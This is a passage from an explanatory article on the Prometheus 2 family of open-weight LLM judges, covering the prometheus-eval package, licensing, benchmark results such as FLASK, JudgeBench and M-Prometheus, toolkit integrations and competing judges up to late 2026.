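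Reference answers still matter. Without one, the 8x7B model's correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.679 to 0.616. The 0.411 is slightly below the 0.420 that Mixtral reached with a reference answer before it was trained as a judge, so on this test leaving out the reference answer lowered the correlation about as much as that training had raised it.

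The training data is also entirely in English. Kim and colleagues advised developers to use model judges together with human evaluation, not instead of it.

### Using the package

prometheus-eval puts the user's material into the right prompt, sends it to the judge and extracts the score from the reply. To run the judge locally, the user installs both prometheus-eval and vLLM. The example below is a shortened version of one in the README of Prometheus-Eval, in which the judge grades advice to someone after a break-up:

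```python
from prometheus_eval import PrometheusEval
from prometheus_eval.vllm import VLLM
from prometheus_eval.prompts import SCORE_RUBRIC_TEMPLATE, ABSOLUTE_PROMPT

llm = VLLM(model="prometheus-eval/prometheus-7b-v2.0")
judge = PrometheusEval(model=llm, absolute_grade_template=ABSOLUTE_PROMPT)

rubric = SCORE_RUBRIC_TEMPLATE.format(
    criteria="Does the response show empathy?",
    score1_description="Ignores the person's feelings.",
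    score2_description="Notices them but shows little empathy.",
    score3_description="Shows empathy but can miss the point.",
    score4_description="Shows empathy, with small lapses.",
    score5_description="Shows real understanding throughout.",
)

feedback, score = judge.single_absolute_grade(
    instruction="How do I cope with a break-up?",
    response="I'm sorry you're going through this. ...",
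    rubric=rubric,
    reference_answer="This must be a painful time. ...",
)
```

After the imports, the first two commands load the model and create the judge, the next fills in the rubric, and the last grades the response. In the README's full version, `feedback` is a paragraph that praises the response for acknowledging the person's pain and suggesting practical steps, and `score` is 5.

The template is the easiest part to get wrong. According to Prometheus-Eval's *API Reference*, the default template has no place for a reference answer. Accuracy depends heavily on reference answers, so a user who has good ones should explicitly choose `ABSOLUTE_PROMPT`, as the example does. The package also includes ready-made rubrics for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, factual validity and reasoning.

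For pairwise ranking, the user calls `single_relative_grade` with two responses and a criterion, but no descriptions of the five scores. The function returns feedback and either A or B. In the README's example, two responses explain the fall of the Roman Empire, and the criterion is whether the answer supports its claims with evidence. The judge picks the one that cites three historians. It cannot look up whether those historians wrote what the response attributes to them, so a response with invented citations might also have won.

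Each function has a batch version, `absolute_grade` or `relative_grade`, that takes lists of instructions and responses. The developers claim that this is more than 10 times as fast as grading responses one by one, which is plausible because vLLM can process many prompts at once. The batch functions also retry failed gradings, up to 10 times by default.

The 7B model needs 16 GB of graphics memory, which some consumer cards have. Its weights alone take about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. The 8x7B model's weights take about 94 GB, more than a single 80 GB data-centre card can hold without quantization. For smaller machines, the team's Hugging Face page also has the 7B model in GGUF, a file format that programs such as llamafile use for quantized models.

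The same code can also call a judge on somebody else's server through LiteLLM, a library that gives many companies' APIs a common interface. To use GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the user changes the line that loads the model and keeps the rubric and the data. Although the package is meant to avoid depending on OpenAI, this option makes it easy to grade a sample with both judges and see where they disagree. Using a hosted judge does mean sending the sample off the user's computer.

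The developers label the package as beta, and its documentation is inconsistent. The README passes a loaded model to the judge, while Prometheus-Eval's *Quick Start* passes only the model's name. The README's pairwise example loads a model but never uses it. A beginner who combines code from the two pages may get an error.

Some of the bugs affected scores. *Prometheus-eval*, a 2025 page from Safety, a company that checks Python packages for security flaws, lists 0.1.20 as the latest version. That version fixed "wrong parsing of score results," 0.1.19 had also changed the parser, and 0.1.17 had fixed relative grading. *A package for evaluating the performance of language models with Prometheus*, a listing on the package index Libraries.io, shows that 0.1.17 was still current on 14 June 2024, so 0.1.20 came out later. It would be sensible to rerun a few items before relying on grades from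 an earlier version.

### Whether the licence allows commercial use

The paper and the model card give different licence terms for the Prometheus 2 models. In the paper, Kim and colleagues put the models under the Apache 2.0 licence and wrote that people could use them commercially. Only the Preference Collection, which they intended for research, was subject to OpenAI's terms of use, because GPT-4 had written the feedback in it. The model card on Hugging Face (*prometheus-eval/prometheus-7b-v2.0*) also lists Apache 2.0, but further down it makes both datasets and Prometheus 2 itself subject to OpenAI's terms.

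The difference matters because OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models. A company that only uses Prometheus 2 to test its own chatbot is not obviously doing that. Training a chatbot on the judge's scores is more doubtful, yet the card recommends this use when it suggests Prometheus 2 as a reward model. It is unclear whether OpenAI's terms, which are a contract with its customers, bind someone who only downloads the weights. The "Apache 2.0" label on the card does not settle the question, so a company planning to train a commercial product this way would need legal advice.

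### BiGGen Bench

The team's next project was a test set for language models in general, built around the kind of rubric that Prometheus uses. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes 765 test items in 77 tasks, which cover nine abilities such as planning, reasoning, safety and tool use. Every item has its own reference answer and rubric, so responses can be scored on details that a general rubric for helpfulness would miss. For one item, the score depends on whether the response predicts that a character called Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of a past experience.

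Eighteen of the researchers wrote the first items by hand, with native speakers contributing the multilingual ones. GPT-4 then generated more from these examples, and the researchers checked one another's work. They used direct assessment so that they could add a new model without comparing it with all the earlier ones. They graded 103 models with five different judges. prometheus-eval has supported the benchmark since version 0.1.15, and the team released a variant of the large judge for it, *prometheus-bgb-8x7b-v2.0*. Hugging Face shows that Kim uploaded this variant on 11 April 2024.

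BiGGen Bench was difficult for the judges too. On 2,840 responses that people had also scored, the correlation with the human scores was 0.472 for Prometheus 2 8x7B and 0.599 for GPT-4. Prometheus's own developers still relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for some of their main findings, including their analysis of how scores rise with model size.

### M-Prometheus

In April 2025, a group that included Kim extended the family to other languages with *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). They trained judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They kept the English data from Prometheus 2 and added data in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, plus 80,000 graded translations. They generated the new data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than GPT-4 because Claude was more fluent outside English. Half of the new direct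 assessment examples have no reference answer, so that the judges would learn to work without one.

The table compares them with the untrained Qwen models and with GPT-4o. The first three columns show how often a judge picked the better of two answers, and the last shows how well its ranking of book translations matched people's (1 would be a perfect match):

| Judge | MM-Eval (up to 18 languages) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | RewardBench (English) | Literary translation |
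|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.9% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 0.177 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.394 |

The 14B judge, which can run on a single graphics card, beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval and literary translation. GPT-4o was clearly better on the other two tests.

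Less than a year after Prometheus 2's release, an ordinary Qwen model of about the same size, with no training as a judge, beat it on all four tests. Pombal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the Prometheus 2 data alone, and it scored 77.7% on RewardBench, slightly below the 78.2% it had scored without that training. Mistral 7B reached only 70.8% after training on the same 300,000 grading examples, so a good base model mattered more than this training for picking the better of two English answers.

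Training helped more when judges scored answers one at a time. In another experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 30 answers to each question in French, Chinese and Hindi, a judge scored them all, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. They then estimated how often the chosen answers would beat the model's ordinary ones, where 50% would mean the judge had made no difference. The chosen answers won 55.9% of the time when the judge was Qwen2.5 7B without training as a judge, 62.6% with Prometheus 2 7B and 66.4% with M-Prometheus 7B. A larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, decided which answers won, so these percentages don't measure the preferences of people who speak the languages.

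## Use in other toolkits, and competition from newer judges (2024 to 2026)

Several toolkits for building or testing language model applications added support for Prometheus 2, mostly without using the prometheus-eval package. LlamaIndex and Haystack published worked examples, while distilabel and LangCheck built the judge into their software.

### How the toolkits run Prometheus 2

LlamaIndex's *Prometheus-2 Cookbook* is a notebook that uses a single question about a Paul Graham essay. LlamaIndex took the prompts from the prometheus-eval repository but didn't install the package. It ran the judge on a rented Hugging Face server and used OpenAI's models to index the essay and answer the question, so the setup wasn't local.

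The notebook shows some of the weaknesses that LlamaIndex had seen in its trial of the first Prometheus. In the correctness test, the judge took off a point for omissions despite an instruction in the prompt not to penalise them. In the pairwise test, the two answers were identical except for one extra clause, and the judge preferred the longer one because it was more comprehensive. This was partly due to the prompt, whose rubric was only to pick A if A was better and B if B was better.

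Haystack's *RAG Evaluation with Prometheus 2* describes a custom component for Haystack, a framework for building RAG systems. The component fills in the Prometheus prompt, runs the 7B model through Haystack's own model loader and extracts the score. In a trial on 10 answers that Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, gave to biomedical questions, the average scores were 3.9 for correctness, 4.3 for relevance and 3.5 for logical organisation. The trial shows that the code works, but no person or other judge graded the same answers to check whether the scores were accurate. Haystack told readers to test the judge on their own material before relying on it.

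distilabel, a tool for generating and grading training data, includes a ready-made Prometheus class. Argilla's *PrometheusEval*, the documentation page for this class, covers both grading formats and the same five default rubrics as the package. The examples load the weights through vLLM and import only distilabel's own code. The sample output gives a score of 6 on a scale that stops at 5, so it is evidently a placeholder and not the result of a real run.

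The source code of LangCheck, a toolkit for testing language model applications, shows more clearly that it does not depend on the prometheus-eval package, which it never imports. It uses vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library, and loads the 7B Prometheus model. In a comment, the developers say they adapted the prompts from the prometheus-eval repository. The class that loads the model supports only English, and only metrics that have their own Prometheus prompt.

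A fifth toolkit, LangTest, offers a metric called `prometheus_eval`. John Snow Labs' *Evaluating Long-Form Responses with Prometheus-Eval and Langtest* uses it to check whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still gives the same answers to medical questions after LangTest adds typing errors or swaps words. The metric returns true or false instead of a score from 1 to 5. The instructions install only LangTest, so it is unclear whether LangTest calls the prometheus-eval package.

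Toolkits can easily do without the package because it is a thin wrapper around a prompt and a model. prometheus-eval's Hugging Face page for the 7B model recommends the package but also includes the full prompts for people who don't want to use it. A toolkit that already has code for running models gains little from adding the package as a dependency.

Uptake of the package and uptake of the checkpoints should be measured separately. Someone who uses Prometheus through distilabel downloads the checkpoint but not the package, while someone who uses prometheus-eval to call GPT-4 downloads only the package.

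### The reasons adopters give

Haystack gave four reasons for wanting an open judge: private data stays on the user's machine, proprietary models' training data is unknown, their behaviour can change over time, and they are expensive to run repeatedly. John Snow Labs complained about closed source code, uncontrolled versions and cost. In its notebook, LlamaIndex mentions transparency, controllability and affordability, in a passage that repeats the abstract of the Prometheus 2 paper almost word for word.

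These reasons are largely Kim and colleagues' arguments, so they are weak evidence that the adopters had run into the problems themselves. The exception is privacy, which Kim's team had barely mentioned and Haystack put first. But none of these adopters described having to stop using a proprietary judge.

### Downloads, stars and code activity

The 7B model had 13,776 downloads in the month before late August 2026, according to prometheus-eval's Hugging Face page, which is a lot for a specialised model more than two years old. Selene 1, a newer judge from the evaluation company Atla, had 181 in the month before late July 2026, according to Atla's page *Selene 1 Llama 3.3 70B*. Some of the difference is to be expected, because Selene 1 has ten times as many parameters and needs far more expensive hardware. Atla's 8-billion-parameter judge, Selene Mini, is a fairer comparison. A mirror of its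 page showed 569 monthly downloads in January 2026, about one twenty-fourth of the later Prometheus figure.

A download count doesn't show how many people use a model, or what for. Automated jobs often download a model again each time they run, so 46 jobs running ten times a day would produce the whole Prometheus figure. Some researchers download Prometheus only to compare it with their own judges. The count can also understate use, since a company that downloads the model once can grade millions of answers with it.

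Figures for the package are harder to find. PyPI, the index users install it from, doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate," partly because the installer can reuse a local copy instead of downloading a package again.

GitHub stars, which users add to bookmark a repository, give a rough idea of interest in the package. The team's GitHub page, Prometheus-Eval, showed 796 stars for the package's repository in late 2024. By late May 2026, the tracker SourcePulse counted 1,085. The repository had gained 15 of those in the previous 30 days, close to its average monthly rate since late 2024.

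However, the developers seem to have mostly stopped working on the code. A mirror of the GitHub listing for prometheus-eval gives the repository's last update as 25 April 2025, the month M-Prometheus came out. In May 2026, SourcePulse also listed the last commit as about a year old and found no new issues or pull requests in the previous 30 days. Developers who adopt the package now will probably have to fix any incompatibility with newer versions of vLLM themselves.

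### JudgeBench: telling right answers from wrong ones

Most tests of Prometheus measure agreement with human preferences or with GPT-4. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges could recognise a correct answer to a difficult question. They collected questions with known solutions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When it got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and were about equally long on average, so a judge couldn't succeed by favouring a style or a length.

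Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It got credit for a pair if it picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and declared a tie the other time.

| Judge | Score | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | 40.9% | – |
| Skywork 8B, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
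| GPT-4o | 56.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | – |

Tan and colleagues wrote that all the fine-tuned judges except Skywork's did significantly worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%. A judge would score 50% if it guessed once per pair and kept that guess when the answers were swapped. A judge that guessed anew each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Prometheus 2 7B scored clearly above 25%.

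Its main problem was inconsistency. It changed its verdict on 183 pairs when the order was reversed, and it seems to have got about 122 of the other 167 right, or 73%. That count is approximate because 73 of its 700 verdicts were unreadable. A user could run every comparison in both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts. The remaining verdicts would be more reliable, but on material this hard about half the pairs would be lost.

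Training had still helped a great deal. Tan and colleagues also tested an early Mistral 7B model, which they identified as the base of Prometheus 2 7B. With a simple prompt, it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.4%. (In this comparison their appendix gives Prometheus 38.3%, which is its score on the knowledge questions alone.)

But a newer general model could make up for a lack of judge training. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Prometheus 2 8x7B, which has almost six times as many parameters. The prompts differed, and Llama was prompted to work out its own answer before judging, which probably helped. Judge training could still add about 12 points to the same Llama model's score, as Skywork's result shows.

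Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. If judging depends this much on solving, more grading examples can't much improve a judge built on a weak model. But the test covers only factual and logical correctness, not how well a judge applies a rubric for empathy or clarity. The judges also presumably had no reference answer, since it would have given away the solution.

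### Prompting a general model instead

Developers can also skip training a judge and instead write a better prompt for a general open model. *Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation*, Roucher's tutorial in Hugging Face's cookbook, does this with Mixtral 8x7B, the base model for the larger Prometheus 2.

In the tutorial's dataset, two people rated each answer to a user's question on a four-level scale. Their scores correlated at only 0.563, so Roucher kept answers on which they agreed and sampled seven from each level, 28 in all. Roucher first asked Mixtral to rate the answers from 0 to 10, and its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.567. The correlation rose to 0.843 with a second prompt, which described what earned each score from 1 to 4 and asked for a written evaluation before the score.

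Those two changes are also the core of the Prometheus format, a rubric and feedback before the score. Here Mixtral needed only instructions to use them. (The second prompt also promised the model 100 graphics processors for a correct rating, and Roucher jokingly credited this with a few points of the gain.)

With 28 items, 0.843 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.93. The figure is also inflated, because Roucher dropped the cases on which people disagreed and chose equal numbers of good and bad answers. Kim and colleagues' much larger FLASK test is better evidence about Mixtral, which graded clearly better there after judge training. Still, the tutorial shows that a developer should try a better prompt before concluding that a general model can't grade.

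### Newer specialised judges

Some companies released small judges that were more flexible than Prometheus 2. When Flow AI announced Flow Judge in 2024, it credited the Prometheus models with significant progress but wanted a small, flexible judge for testing complete applications. Flow Judge has 3.8 billion parameters and can grade pass/fail or on a three-point or five-point scale. Atla's Selene Mini can score answers, sort them into categories or choose between two. Atla reported that Selene Mini beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks.

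Results for Flow AI's *Flow-Judge-v0.1* show how much a judge's ranking can depend on who made the test. On Feedback Bench, which Kim's team built, Prometheus 2 7B has a correlation of 0.878, GPT-4o mini 0.797 and Flow Judge 0.787. On Flow AI's own pass/fail test, Flow Judge beat GPT-4o mini, with an F1 score of 0.955 against 0.910 (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds). Llama 3.1 8B, which is about twice as large as Flow Judge and has no judge training, scored 0.923. On RAGTruth, an outside test for invented facts in RAG output, Llama had a higher F1 score than Flow Judge on all three tasks.

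In May 2025 Galtea, a company that sells AI testing, compared Flow Judge, Selene Mini and Patronus AI's Glider, but did not include Prometheus. Glider and Selene Mini did better on most of the datasets than Flow Judge or Phi-3.5-mini, the general model from which Flow AI had made Flow Judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far better than all the small models at recognising unsafe answers.

Mozilla.ai, which had run the first Prometheus on a laptop, now also supports Flow Judge. Its documentation page *FlowJudge* describes a wrapper that lets developers use the judge to check a model's output against their own criteria and rubric.

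Research on specialised judges has continued. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes a 7B judge that beat another judge of the same size by 22.6% on JudgeBench, and found that judging ability correlated with general ability. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that 2B, 4B and 8B judges agreed with human preferences more closely than general models of similar size did. The 8B version graded 1,000 samples, with written reasoning, in under 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training a small judge can therefore still be worthwhile, though the general models named for comparison, such as Qwen2.5-72B, date from 2024.

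### Where Prometheus stands in late 2026

Researchers still compare Prometheus 2 with other judges. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) includes it among 13 candidate judges of code. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested it alongside open models of many sizes and concluded that most specialised models are too limited to serve as general-purpose judges. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the first Prometheus in 2024.

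The later M-Prometheus models are more stable than Prometheus 2. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of judges' preferences between answers, so lower scores are better. Prometheus 2 7B scored 0.368, only about 8% better than its base model, while M-Prometheus 7B scored 0.213, half its base model's score. A stable judge can still be inaccurate, since one that gives every answer a 3 is perfectly stable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about local judges, whose stable scores need not match people's.

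Haystack had ended its 2024 article by suggesting that general open models might soon be good enough to use as judges. At larger sizes they now match well-known proprietary ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark published in November, judges compare answers on several separate criteria. These are results from one of its English tests. The F1 score here gives each possible verdict equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the commonest one:

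| Judge | F1 | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B (open weights) | 41.5 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open weights) | 38.2 | 100% |
| Always the commonest verdict | 25.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open weights) | 20.2 | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open weights) | 12.0 | 31.3% |

Qwen3-32B, with no special training as a judge, scored within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro and higher than GPT-5. All of the judges were less accurate than always choosing the most common verdict, which would have been right 65.4% of the time. The two small general models did worse than that strategy even on F1, partly because many of their outputs were invalid. Both are from 2024, and newer small models may do better, but the result suggests that small judges still benefit from training in the format they will use.

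Prometheus 2 is not in that table, and including it would require using a format other than the two it was trained on. A general model like Qwen3-32B now looks like the better starting point for a local judge. Its 4-bit quantized weights take about 16 GB, only slightly more than the unquantized weights of Prometheus 2 7B, although quantization might lower Qwen's score. Prometheus 2 remains a reasonable choice for a team that has good reference answers and a five-point rubric but only a small graphics card, or that needs new scores to be comparable with its existing scores from the same model.
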